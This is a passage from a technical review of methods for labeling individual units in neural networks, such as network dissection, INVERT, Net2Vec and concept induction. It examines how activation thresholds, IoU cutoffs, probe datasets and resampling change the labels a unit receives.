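Longer labels are also more distinctive. With one concept per label, several units often shared a label, and 15 units were labeled "pool table". With three concepts, 97% of the labels were unique, which Mu and Andreas take as a sign that units are more specialized than network dissection suggests. But 1,105 concepts and three ways of joining them allow about 12 billion formulas of length three, so two units that do nearly the same thing will easily get different labels.

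La Rosa and Gilpin developed a search that is guaranteed to find the best formula up to a given length. On Broden, with formulas of up to three concepts, beam search missed the best formula for 9% of the units tested in ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet. The loss in score was small. For the ResNet units where the two searches disagreed, the average IoU was 0.073 with beam search and 0.077 with the best formula. Formulas with the same score could also differ in meaning. One beam search label was "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but the dataset has no such images to support this. An equally good formula excluded dining rooms only for flowers, which do occur there.

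Formulas can also describe neurons in text models. Mu and Andreas studied a model that reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The concepts were individual words, parts of speech and the amount of overlap between the sentences. One neuron was active mainly when the second sentence contained "nobody", with an IoU of 0.465, and it pushed the model toward "contradiction". When they changed "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the model wrongly predicted a contradiction. In this model, the better a formula described a neuron, the more often the model was wrong when that neuron was active (a correlation of −0.60 between IoU and accuracy). In the scene classifier, the correlation was positive, at 0.31. A short rule about words is usually a shortcut in a task that requires understanding both sentences,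 so a neuron that follows one closely is likely to cause errors.

### Combinations of units

A concept may also need several units. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, turned the procedure around: they started from a concept and looked for the weighted combination of a layer's units that outlines it best. For each of 682 concepts with pixel annotations in Broden, they learned weights $w_k$ and predicted the concept's mask as

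$$M(\mathbf{x}; \mathbf{w}) = \sigma\!\left(\sum_k w_k \, \mathbb{1}[A_k(\mathbf{x}) > T_k]\right),$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 wherever unit $k$ is above its threshold and 0 elsewhere, and $\sigma$ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. A pixel belongs to the predicted mask if the result is above one half. Giving all the weight to one unit brings back network dissection.

The combination did at least as well as the best single unit for 76% of the concepts in AlexNet's conv5 and 92% in conv1. Most of the exceptions were concepts with few examples or very small objects. Fong and Vedaldi learned the weights on one part of Broden and measured the overlap on another, so this improvement, unlike the IoU gains from longer formulas, is not just a closer fit to the same images. About eight conv5 units were enough for the best average result on materials and parts, 16 for objects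 and 128 for colors.

They also found that one unit often overlaps with several concepts. Conv5 unit 66 overlapped with sheep, horses and cows, and seems to respond to the torsos of farm animals. In many photographs of a concept, the best single unit for that concept had no overlap with it, usually because the unit's activation never reached the threshold. An IoU summed over the dataset doesn't reveal these misses, since a unit's score can come from a few images.

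These results suggest that a network with few detectors can still represent many concepts. Networks trained without human labels have few object detectors, but combining units improved their scores by a factor of five or six, compared with two to four for networks trained with labels. Both kinds of network seem to represent many of the same concepts, but those trained without labels spread them over more units. Net2Vec shows that a concept can be read out of a layer, which is a weaker claim than that any one unit represents it, and it does not produce better labels for individual units.

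### Ranking images instead of comparing masks

Outlining objects is expensive, and neurons without an activation map cannot be compared with outlines. INVERT, the method that Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, needs only a list of which concepts each image contains. It reduces the unit's response to one number $f(x)$ per image and computes the *AUC*, the share of pairs that the unit puts in the right order:

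$$\mathrm{AUC}(f, c) = \frac{1}{|X_0|\,|X_1|} \sum_{x \in X_0} \sum_{y \in X_1} \mathbb{1}[f(x) < f(y)],$$

where $X_1$ is the set of images with the concept and $X_0$ the set without it. A value of 1 means that every image with the concept activates the unit more than every image without it, and 0.5 is what guessing would give. INVERT has no activation threshold, so weak activations count as well. It borrows logical formulas and beam search from Mu and Andreas.

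Bykov and colleagues tested INVERT on output neurons, whose correct labels are known. In three ImageNet classifiers, INVERT found the right class for 73% to 87% of these neurons, while network dissection did so for 19% to 20%. The comparison puts network dissection at a disadvantage, because these neurons give one number per picture and the masks came from rectangular boxes drawn around the objects. In two networks whose outputs are maps, network dissection was right about 95% of the time, and INVERT scored 95% and 99%. These results show that INVERT works on neurons for which network dissection was not designed, but they provide little evidence about the labels either method gives to convolutional units.

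A high AUC can be misleading when the concept is rare, like a single class in ImageNet's validation set (50 images among 50,000). If 2,000 other images activate a unit more strongly than any of the 50, the AUC can still be 0.96, even though none of the top 2,000 images show the labeled class. INVERT also tends to return narrow labels. For one unit, "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck" had an AUC of 0.96 and covered 0.3% of the images. When Bykov and colleagues required the label to cover at least 1% of the images, INVERT returned a formula about public transport and motor vehicles other than cars, with an AUC of 0.82.

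INVERT also reports whether a unit's activations differ significantly between images with and without the concept. Bykov and colleagues added this test because the low IoUs of network dissection could be due to chance. The test guards against the worst labels, but a standard significance test assumes that somebody chose the concept beforehand, whereas INVERT picks the best of more than a thousand. A significant result also doesn't mean that the label is right. INVERT labeled one unit "African chameleon", but after the researchers added 50 images with Chinese writing on them, it labeled the unit "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99.

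### What is still in use

Researchers now cite network dissection mostly as the starting point of the field, but they still use Broden and the overlap measure. *Probing the Probes* (2025) takes images and masks for 148 object concepts from Broden. La Rosa and Gilpin's work on optimal formulas uses Broden with the original 0.5% threshold and treats units with an IoU below 0.04 as uninterpretable. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), also by La Rosa and Gilpin, replaces the human annotators with a segmentation model that outlines any concept a user types in. For the strongest activations of a scene classifier's units, the resulting formulas had an average IoU of 0.079, compared with 0.070 for formulas based on human outlines. This method removes much of the annotation work, but the segmentation model's mistakes can cause errors in the labels.

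INVERT is now used mainly as a baseline. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) compares it with CLIP-Dissect and with a new method, also called LINE, in which a language model proposes a label, an image generator draws it, and the unit's response guides the next proposal. On a benchmark that tests labels with generated images, LINE had an AUC of 0.97 on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, compared with 0.88 for INVERT and 0.87 for CLIP-Dissect. The benchmark suits LINE particularly well, since LINE also picks its labels by their effect on generated images. Net2Vec is also used mainly as a baseline, for instance in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023), but work on sparse autoencoders has taken up its idea of combining units again.

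Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, match SAE features from image models to attributes that people have annotated, such as a bird's striped belly. They count a feature as active on an image if its activation is above zero, and they measure agreement by the F1 score, which equals 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), so it ranks labels in the same order as IoU. Because training can split one concept among several features, they also match attributes to groups of features. A group counts as active on an image if at least one of its features is active. They build each group by adding features one at a time until the F1 score stops rising. Groups matched the annotations better than single features did.

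They then checked the matches on pairs of generated images that differ in one attribute, such as the same bird with a plain and a striped belly. A feature that only correlates with stripes, for example because it detects the kind of tree striped birds tend to sit in, should not react to the change. SAEs with larger dictionaries matched the annotations better but tended to do worse on this test, so a better overlap score did not guarantee that the features responded to the attribute itself.

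## How the thresholds decide the label

Network dissection has two settings, an activation threshold (the top 0.5%) and an IoU cutoff (0.04). Changing the cutoff can add or remove a unit's label, but it cannot change which concept overlaps most with the unit. The activation threshold determines the unit's mask, so changing it can give the unit a different label.

### Concepts that are too large or too small

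Suppose a unit's mask covers a share $q$ of the scored pixels and a concept covers a share $p$. The overlap cannot be larger than the smaller of the two areas, and the union cannot be smaller than the larger one, so

$$\mathrm{IoU} \le \frac{\min(p, q)}{\max(p, q)}.$$

For a mask that covers 0.5% of the pixels, this gives the following limits:

| Share of pixels covered by the concept | Highest possible IoU |
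|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02 |
| 0.1% | 0.20 |
| 0.5% | 1.00 |
| 2% | 0.25 |
| 9.1% | 0.055 |
| 12.5% | 0.04 |
| 25% | 0.02 |

A concept that covers more than 12.5% or less than 0.02% of the pixels can never pass the 0.04 cutoff, however closely the unit's activity matches it. The upper limit matters most for colors. Broden's pixels are divided among 11 colors, so the average color covers 9.1% of them and can only just pass. If black covers 15%, a unit that is active only on black pixels will not count as a detector of black.

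These limits are approximate for real units because Bau and colleagues set the activation threshold over all the images in Broden but score a concept only on images with annotations in its category. If a unit responds mainly to textures, its mask may cover 3% of the area of the texture images instead of 0.5%, which raises the limit for common textures.

### How much overlap 0.04 requires

If the mask and the concept have the same size and share a fraction $s$ of their area, the IoU is $s/(2 - s)$. An IoU of 0.04 requires $s$ of only about 7.7%, so a unit can count as a lamp detector even when 92% of its mask lies on other things and the mask misses 92% of the lamp area.

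This is still much more than chance. Two unrelated masks that each cover 0.5% of the pixels would share 0.0025% of them, for an IoU of about 0.0025, so the cutoff is 16 times higher. If a concept covers a fraction $p$ of the pixels and the unit's mask covers a fraction $q$, the IoU expected by chance is about $pq/(p + q - pq)$, which is never more than $q$, or 0.005 here. The best of 1,197 concepts will score somewhat higher than this by luck. A unit just above the cutoff is therefore probably related to the concept, but it may be a poor detector.

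Many labels are close to the cutoff. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) applied network dissection to a ResNet18 trained on scenes and found an average IoU of 0.05. On average, 14% of a unit's mask lay on the concept in its label, and the mask covered 15% of the concept's area. For AlexNet, the average IoU was 0.03.

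The effect of the IoU cutoff also depends on the activation threshold. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, a 2020 study by Bau, Zhu and colleagues, kept the top 1% of activations but left the IoU cutoff at 0.04. This doubles the size of the largest concept that can pass, to 25% of the pixels. *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (2019) kept the top 5%. With a mask that large, no concept is too big to pass 0.04, and a randomly placed mask would have an expected IoU of 0.042 with any concept that covers 20% of the pixels. An activation threshold that loose would require a higher IoU cutoff to rule out chance overlap.

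### The same units at different activation thresholds

Zhou and colleagues tested how the activation threshold affects the labels in the conv5 layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, keeping between 0.25% and 4% of the activations. When they kept less than 0.5%, they found fewer object labels, because the small masks missed some objects. When they kept more, color and texture labels replaced object labels. One unit responded selectively to paintings and another to horses, but at loose thresholds the best label for both was "brown". Zhou and colleagues chose a tight threshold because it shows these more specific responses.

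Part of this shift comes from the size of the mask alone. When the mask grows from 0.5% to 4% of the pixels, the highest possible IoU for the average color rises from 0.055 to 0.44. For an object that covers 0.5% of the pixels, it falls from 1 to 0.125. But "horse" and "brown" can also both be right, if the unit responds most strongly to horses and more weakly to anything brown. In that case, "horse" is a fair label for the top 0.5% of activations but misleading for the rest.

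La Rosa and colleagues varied the threshold much further. They took 100 random units, kept between 0.5% and 50% of the activations, and labeled the units with logical formulas instead of single concepts. Colors again became more common as the range widened, and objects less common. They also widened the range upward from the lowest activations above zero.

They rejected mask size as an explanation for the result for two reasons. One is that the average outlined region has a similar area for colors and objects, yet the two categories moved in opposite directions. This argument is weak because IoU depends on how much of the whole dataset a concept covers, not on the size of each region. In Broden, the average color appears in about 120 times as many images as the average object.

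Their better argument is that activation ranges of the same size led to different kinds of labels depending on whether they came from the top or the bottom of the activations. If only mask size mattered, the labels should have been similar. So the units probably do respond to different things at different activation strengths, although part of the shift toward colors is purely arithmetic.

### A "building" neuron at four thresholds

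*Concept induction* is a labeling method in which a reasoning program receives images that strongly activate a neuron and images that do not, and searches a large knowledge base for a description that fits the first set but not the second. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) tested such labels for the 64 neurons in the last hidden layer of a scene classifier. The knowledge base had about two million classes derived from Wikipedia.

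They collected images of each concept from Google and measured how often a neuron was active on images with and without the concept in its label. They expressed the thresholds as percentages of the highest activation recorded for the neuron:

| Label and neuron | With the concept: above 0 | Without it: above 0 | Without it: above 20% | Without it: above 40% | Without it: above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
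| Building (0) | 89% | 72% | 40% | 12% | 2% |
| Central reservation (43) | 96% | 85% | 58% | 20% | 3% |
| Skyscraper (54) | 99% | 70% | 27% | 7% | 1% |
| Buffet (62) | 84% | 33% | 12% | 4% | 1% |

If any activation above zero counts as active, the "building" neuron hardly distinguishes buildings from other things. With the threshold at 60% of its maximum activation, it is active on only 2% of the images without a building. But raising the threshold also lowers the share of building images that activate it, so the 2% alone does not show that the label works well at that level. A threshold set as a percentage of the maximum also depends on a single image, because one new image with an unusually high activation raises both the maximum and the threshold.

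Dalal and colleagues define a label's *error margin* as the share of images without the labeled concept that activate the neuron. About 12% of images without a buffet push the "buffet" neuron above 20% of its maximum. They suggest that when the neuron exceeds this threshold, the network has detected a buffet, and that this conclusion is wrong in at most about 12% of cases. However, the error rate among activating images also depends on how common buffets are. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 images show a buffet. At most 84 of these would activate the neuron, along with about 1,225 of the other 9,900. The conclusion would then be wrong for about 94% of the activating images.

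The error margins also differed between image collections. On 1,050 images from ADE20K, a dataset of annotated scenes, the "buffet" neuron exceeded 20% of its maximum on 26% of the images without a buffet, more than twice the share for the Google images. For most other labels the researchers highlight, the shares were lower on ADE20K.

Requiring several neurons to be active together can also reduce false alarms, as raising the threshold does. Three neurons labeled "skyscraper" were each active on between 52% and 70% of images without skyscrapers. All three were active together on only 29% of those images, but still on 95% of the skyscraper images. However, the label then describes the group rather than any one neuron.

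### Comparing networks and labeling units

Bau and colleagues defend their IoU cutoff on the grounds that a different value would change the number of detectors in every network but not the order of the networks. This is a good defense for comparing networks, which was their main use of the method. Suppose one network has 100 detectors at a cutoff of 0.04 and 40 at 0.08, while another has 60 and 20. The first has more detectors at either cutoff. Some labels may be wrong, but that does not affect the comparison as long as wrong labels are about equally common in both networks.

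The stable order does not show that any particular label is right. In this example, 60 units of the first network have a label at one cutoff and none at the other, and the order gives no reason to prefer either cutoff. The defense also applies only to the IoU cutoff. A looser activation threshold produces more color and texture labels, so it could affect a comparison between a network with many texture units and one with many object units.

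Researchers can easily slip from comparing models to interpreting single units. In *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models*, Khakzar, Musatian and colleagues (2021) applied network dissection to networks that read chest X-rays, using the same thresholds of 0.5% and 0.04. They write that the cutoff affects the number of detectors but that they are interested in comparing models. For example, giving rare diseases more weight during training raised the number of detectors from 65 to 100. But they also use the labels of single units to explain individual predictions. For X-rays of severe COVID-19, they report that a unit labeled "consolidation" (lung tissue filled with fluid instead of air) contributed most to the severity score.

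That explanation depends on the label of one unit, so the stable order of networks does not support it. Khakzar and colleagues also compute the IoU for a disease only on images that show it, so a "consolidation" unit's score would not change even if it were also active on many X-rays of patients without consolidation.

### Is 0.04 too low?

The philosopher Timo Freiesleben objects to the cutoff in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), which argues against the idea that single units represent human concepts. On this account, having learned a concept partly means being able to judge fairly reliably whether it applies to something. A unit that represents a concept should therefore be active when the concept is present, and removing the unit should impair the network's use of the concept. Freiesleben calls the 0.04 cutoff surprisingly low and notes that Bau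 and colleagues do not explain it. The best example they show has an IoU of only about 0.30. Most units in their ResNet fall below the cutoff for every concept, and only about a quarter of the concepts in the dataset have a matching unit.

IoU measures how much two areas overlap, not how often they match, so Freiesleben is wrong to describe the cutoff as "highlighting the same regions in 4% of cases". Two masks of equal size share 7.7% of their area at an IoU of 0.04 and 46% at 0.30. An overlap of 7.7% is somewhat better than 4%, but it is still far from enough to judge reliably where a concept applies.

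A unit with a low IoU can still be good at telling whether an object is present. Bau and colleagues (2020) found a unit in a scene classifier that had an IoU of only 0.09 with airplanes. They used its highest activation in each picture to separate ImageNet's two airplane classes from the other 998. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on airplanes and the accuracy on everything else, was 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. A unit can respond to part of an airplane, or to a blurry area around it, and still indicate fairly well that an airplane is present. IoU is also a demanding measure. Even the segmentation network that outlined the objects for this study, which was built for that task, had an average IoU of only 23.4% on objects.

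So a cutoff of 0.04 is too low, by itself, to justify calling a unit a "detector", but a stricter cutoff would not fix the problem. A cutoff of 0.10 would have removed the label from the airplane unit, which works fairly well as a detector. The stricter cutoff also would not test Freiesleben's second requirement, that the unit matter to what the network does with the concept.

### Alternatives to a fixed cutoff

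One alternative is to label several ranges of activation instead of only the top. La Rosa and colleagues use a clustering algorithm to divide a unit's activations into five ranges, then find a formula to label each one. The user still has to choose the number of ranges. With more than five, many labels repeated and the average scores fell slightly. An ordinary search for formulas takes over an hour per unit for the top range alone, so they developed a faster search that takes under two minutes. IoU is also hard to compare between ranges. The lowest range had the highest average IoU, 0.27, but its labels were mostly uninformative lists of colors.

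Another option is to correct the overlap for chance. La Rosa and colleagues describe a score called ImRoU, from earlier work by Harth, which reduces the overlap in each picture by

$$r \cdot \frac{|M|\,|S|}{n},$$

where $|M|$ is the size of the unit's mask, $|S|$ is the size of the concept's mask, $n$ is the number of pixels in the picture, and $r$ is a weight. With $r = 1$, this is the overlap that a randomly scattered mask would have. The correction makes it harder for large concepts to win merely because they are large, but it is unfair to scenes. Their masks cover the whole picture, so $|S| = n$ and the expected overlap is all of $|M|$. The corrected score for "kitchen" is then zero even for a unit that is active only in kitchens. A smaller $r$ avoids this, at the price of another setting to choose.

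Researchers can also compare all of a unit's activations with and without the concept. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (Das and Hitzler, 2026) does this with the Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether inputs with the concept tend to have higher activations. The test needs no activation threshold and uses the same pairwise comparisons as the AUC in INVERT. One neuron in the paper's music classifier had the label "crisp and smooth". In a check with very few clips, 70% of the clips that fit the label activated the neuron above 60% of its maximum, compared with 10% of the others. On a separate set of clips, the Mann-Whitney test found no significant difference between the two groups (p = 0.56).

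But with enough data even a tiny difference in activations is significant, so a significant result doesn't show that the difference is large. Das and Hitzler also still need thresholds to find the labels. They treat clips above 60% of a neuron's maximum as positive examples and those below 20% as negative examples, and leave out the rest. They call these values heuristic and acknowledge that other values might produce different labels. INVERT avoids thresholds even in the search for labels, but its labels can have a high AUC without fitting the unit's strongest responses.

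## How the probe dataset changes the label

A unit can get a different label when researchers switch probe datasets, even if they keep the activation threshold and the IoU cutoff fixed. The network hasn't changed, so two labels that disagree cannot both fully describe the unit, and possibly neither does. The best-known evidence comes from a language model and an image classifier whose units researchers labeled using several datasets per model.

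### One neuron, four text collections

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, turns text into lists of numbers. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for neurons in its last layer with meanings that people could recognize. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model: 164,246 questions from the website Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 items from a random sample of Wikipedia, and 198,085 sentences from online novels. BERT places a marker at the start of every text, and the researchers represented each sentence by the activations of the last layer's 768 neurons at this marker.

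On the Quora questions, neuron 221 looked like a detector of song titles. The sentences that activated it most included questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. On the question-answering passages, its top sentences described historical events and began with a date, such as 15 September 1940. On the novels, its top sentences described people taking something out of a pocket or a briefcase. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have had a clear label and no reason to doubt it.

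To find out how common this is, the researchers had people look at sets of ten sentences and note any property the sentences shared, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or sentences drawn at random from a collection. Two people judged each set without knowing whether it was a random draw.

| Origin of the ten sentences | Sets | Both people found a pattern | Only one did | Average number of sentences that fit |
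|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Top for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Random draw | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

People found patterns in the top-activating sentences far more often than in randomly drawn ones, so the top sentences do have something in common. But they found patterns just as often for random directions as for neurons, so a clear pattern is no evidence that a neuron is a special unit of the model. The patterns also changed with the dataset. After merging patterns with the same meaning, Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

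### Why one direction has several themes

Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes, one of which is that each collection covers only a narrow part of the language. A linear classifier could identify with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from, using only the sentence's 768 numbers. The collections therefore occupy different regions of the space, so a neuron's top sentences come from a different region in each collection.

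Another cause is that BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to resemble each other. To test this, the researchers compared the similarities among a direction's top sentences with the similarities between each top sentence and its nearest neighbors in the whole collection. The two distributions overlapped more when people had found a pattern (0.026) than when they had not (0.010). Both values are low on a scale from 0 to 1, so the test supports the explanation but doesn't show how much of the effect it accounts for.

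The last cause is that people see patterns that aren't there. The six annotators' averages ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 reported patterns per direction.

A few odd sentences also appear among the top examples for many neurons. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most unusual 1% of the questions filled 48% of all top-ten places. But these sentences cannot fully explain why the themes changed between collections, because the themes still changed after the researchers removed the most unusual 10%.

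A map can show how the first two causes work together. Each sentence is a point, and a neuron's activation rises from west to east. The Quora questions lie in the south and the sentences from novels far to the north. Questions about songs happen to sit at the eastern edge of the southern cluster, and sentences about pockets at the eastern edge of the northern one, so the ten easternmost questions are all about songs and the ten easternmost sentences from novels are all about pockets. But moving east from a random point on the map does not, in general, lead to more sentences about songs or pockets.

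The paper distinguishes three ways in which a model can represent a concept:

- A **global concept** becomes more common along a direction wherever one starts. On the map, it would become more common toward the east in both clusters.
- A **dataset-level concept** does so only in the region that one dataset occupies. Songs would be an example if their share rose steadily from west to east among the Quora questions but not among the sentences from novels.
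- A **local concept** forms a clump, and there is no direction along which it steadily becomes more common.

Only a global concept justifies a label that is supposed to hold for any text. The researchers looked for such concepts by testing every neuron against 915 common words. They sorted each collection by the neuron's activation, divided it into five equal groups, and checked whether the word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of the neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.6% showed a trend in the same direction in all four collections. This is still about 25 times the rate expected if trends in different collections were unrelated, so some directions in BERT do keep their meaning across collections. But most trends found in one collection did not hold in the others, and the words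 that changed most consistently were ordinary ones such as "can" and "is".

These results come from one model and one way of representing sentences. The researchers looked at earlier layers only informally, but they believe the same thing happens there.

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, argue that their study may avoid the problem. They took their excerpts from the Pile, a large mixture of code, books, academic writing and other text. The top 20 excerpts for each neuron they analyzed came from at least two parts of the Pile, and usually from three to five. A theme found across such a mixture is more convincing than one found only in Quora questions.

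However, mixing collections doesn't guarantee that each is represented among the top examples. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a neuron's ten highest activations in one collection with its ten highest in another, the two ranges overlapped in only 38% of comparisons. In the rest, pooling the two collections would have produced a top ten from just one, and the other's theme would have disappeared. Neo and colleagues acknowledge that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its maximum only in one kind of text. They also had a better safeguard than mixing collections. They chose neurons whose output weights match a particular word, such as "go", and that part of the interpretation does not depend on any probe dataset.

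### One scene classifier, two image collections

Datasets with annotated concepts have the same problem. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied network dissection twice to the same ResNet18, which was trained to recognize scenes, first with 19,733 images from ADE20k and then with 10,103 images from Pascal. Both collections of annotated photographs are part of Broden, so other studies have used them together as one probe dataset.

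In the network's second-to-last layer, 123 neurons passed the IoU cutoff of 0.04 with both datasets. The paper reports that 60 of them got very different labels, but the full list in its appendix has 69. Differences in wording, such as "plant" and "potted plant", did not count.

| Neuron | Label from ADE20k | IoU | Label from Pascal | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | 0.08 | potted plant | 0.19 |
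| 185 | chair | 0.08 | horse | 0.15 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.07 | horse | 0.17 |
| 257 | tent | 0.04 | bus | 0.28 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.19 | TV | 0.09 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the datasets' contents are responsible. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k images. The same scene can also look different in each dataset. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

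Labels for directions were no more stable. For each of 32 concepts, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the network's activations, once with each collection, to find the direction that best separates images with the concept from images without it. Both directions usually separated the images well, but their average cosine similarity was less than 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The direction found for a concept such as *rock* therefore depends on which collection is used. This doesn't prove that either direction is wrong, since several directions can separate the same images.

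The paper recommends a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. To check the resemblance, the researchers used the probe images to retrain only the network's final layer to reproduce the original network's predictions. The retrained version agreed with the original on 75.7% of images with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal, so ADE20k is the better choice for this scene classifier. It is still not a close match, since agreement was 89.3% for a bird classifier tested on images much like its training data. Even a perfect match would support labels only for inputs like those in training, and people often want to know what a unit does on unusual inputs.

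### Are these neurons just polysemantic?

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one concept, do not explain the disagreement. If neuron 239 responded to both pool tables and horses, for example, both labels would be right but incomplete, because each dataset would reveal only one of the two concepts. To test this explanation, they measured the overlap of each neuron with both of its labels. Only seven of the 69 neurons with conflicting labels passed the 0.04 cutoff for both concepts.

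This check is less reliable than it seems, because IoU is low for any concept that is rare in the dataset. Suppose a neuron's mask covers 30% of the area of all horses and 30% of the area of all pool tables, and nothing else. In one collection, horses cover 5,000 pixels and pool tables 100. The mask then has 1,500 pixels on horses and 30 on pool tables. Its IoU is 1,500/5,030, or 0.30, for "horse", but only 30/1,600, or 0.02, for "pool table". In a second collection, where pool tables cover 5,000 pixels and horses 100, the scores are reversed. The two collections give the neuron different labels, and in each the other concept scores below 0.04, although the neuron responds equally well to both.

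So the result rules out neurons that overlap well with both concepts when both are common, but a neuron could still respond to a concept that one collection hardly contains. A better test would use a new set of images with equal numbers of horses and pool tables. Either way, the label "horse" alone is a poor guide to what neuron 239 does outside Pascal.

### Concepts that are not on the list

Network dissection can only return a concept that somebody annotated. If a unit responds to something else, the method returns the available concept that overlaps most with the unit's activations, and the result looks like any other label. This is called the closed vocabulary problem. For example, Broden has no label for vertical rails.

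In the full list of labels that Ramaswamy and colleagues published, seven of the 123 neurons were labeled "pool table" with ADE20k. With Pascal, the same seven were labeled "airplane", "ceiling", "horse", "food", "bird", "motorbike" and "TV monitor". A network that recognizes 365 kinds of scene probably doesn't need seven neurons for pool tables. They seem more likely to respond to various shapes, colors or surfaces that ADE20k has no labels for, and pool tables happen to have some of these properties.

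The list also reflects what people chose to annotate, which may not be what the network distinguishes. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a network's activations to recognize each concept in Broden, and compared the results with how well the scene classifier recognizes its own classes. The median accuracy score, adjusted for how common each category is, was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For example, "toilet", "shower" and "bathtub" were all harder to recognize than "bathroom". The network therefore probably does not recognize bathrooms by first detecting these objects, even if their names are the best matches for some of its neurons.

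A longer list of concepts helps only in part, because the label still depends on the inputs in the probe dataset. This is true even of CLIP-Dissect and language models, which are not limited to annotated concepts. If a language model is given only neuron 221's top Quora questions, its label is unlikely to mention dates or pockets, however large the model's vocabulary.

### Resampling the probe dataset

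A label can also change by chance, since even a well-chosen probe dataset is only a sample. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a limit on this effect. They treat labeling as machine learning in reverse, where one looks for a concept that matches a unit instead of training a network to match a human concept.

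Let $\mathrm{sim}(f,c)$ be the true similarity between unit $f$ and concept $c$ over all the inputs that the sample is meant to represent. Let $\hat c$ be the concept that scores highest on the sample, and $c^*$ the one with the highest true similarity. If the inputs are independent random draws and the list of concepts $C$ is finite, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{sim}(f,\hat c) \;\ge\; \mathrm{sim}(f,c^*) - 2r, \qquad r = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

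Here $n$ is the number of inputs that count toward the score. Every input counts toward accuracy, which is the share of inputs on which the unit and the concept agree. With 10,000 images, Broden's 1,197 concepts and $\delta = 0.05$, the chosen concept's accuracy is within about 0.05 of the best concept's. Using a list of 20,000 words instead would barely change this bound, because it depends on the list's length only through a logarithm.

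For IoU, an image counts only if the unit is active on it or the concept is present. If only 600 of the 10,000 images count, the margin grows to 0.19. Many published labels have an IoU of about 0.05, so a guarantee this loose is useless for them. Accuracy has a tighter guarantee but is less informative. If a unit is active on 1% of images and an unrelated concept is present in another 1%, accuracy is still 98%. These guarantees are worst-case limits, and the actual error is usually smaller. They also apply only to the best concept on the list, which may still describe the unit badly.

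Yan and colleagues therefore also measure stability directly, with a standard statistical method called the bootstrap:

1. Draw images at random from the probe dataset until the new set is as large as the original. The program puts each image back after drawing it, so some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Label the unit using this new set.
3. Repeat this 100 times and count how often each label comes up.
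4. Report the most frequent labels that together account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

The result is a short list of candidates instead of one label. Computing the list can take little time, because the network has to process each image only once. For CLIP-Dissect, 100 repetitions added about 30% to the running time.

| Network | CLIP-Dissect: share of runs with the most frequent label | Network dissection: share of runs with the most frequent label |
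|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 67% | 79% |
| ViT-B/16 | 51% | 91% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 54% | 28% |

For ConvNeXt, network dissection's most frequent label appeared in just over a quarter of the runs on average, and it took seven labels to cover 90% of them. A single run would not reveal this variation. A label that appears in most runs can still be wrong, since a method that gave every unit the same label would also be perfectly stable.

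Yan and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the probability that the list of candidates includes the right concept. They assume that the right concept is among the available ones and that its true similarity exceeds every other concept's by a fixed margin. The first assumption fails when the vocabulary lacks the right concept, which is the closed vocabulary problem. They also treat the 100 runs as independent trials, but the runs all reuse the same images, so an unrepresentative dataset would bias all of them in the same way.

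The bootstrap cannot show how a label would change with a different dataset, because every set drawn from Pascal contains only Pascal images, in roughly the original proportions. Neuron 239 could be labeled "horse" in all 100 runs with Pascal and "pool table" in all 100 runs with ADE20k, and the bootstrap would show complete stability for each dataset.

### SAE labels on new kinds of text

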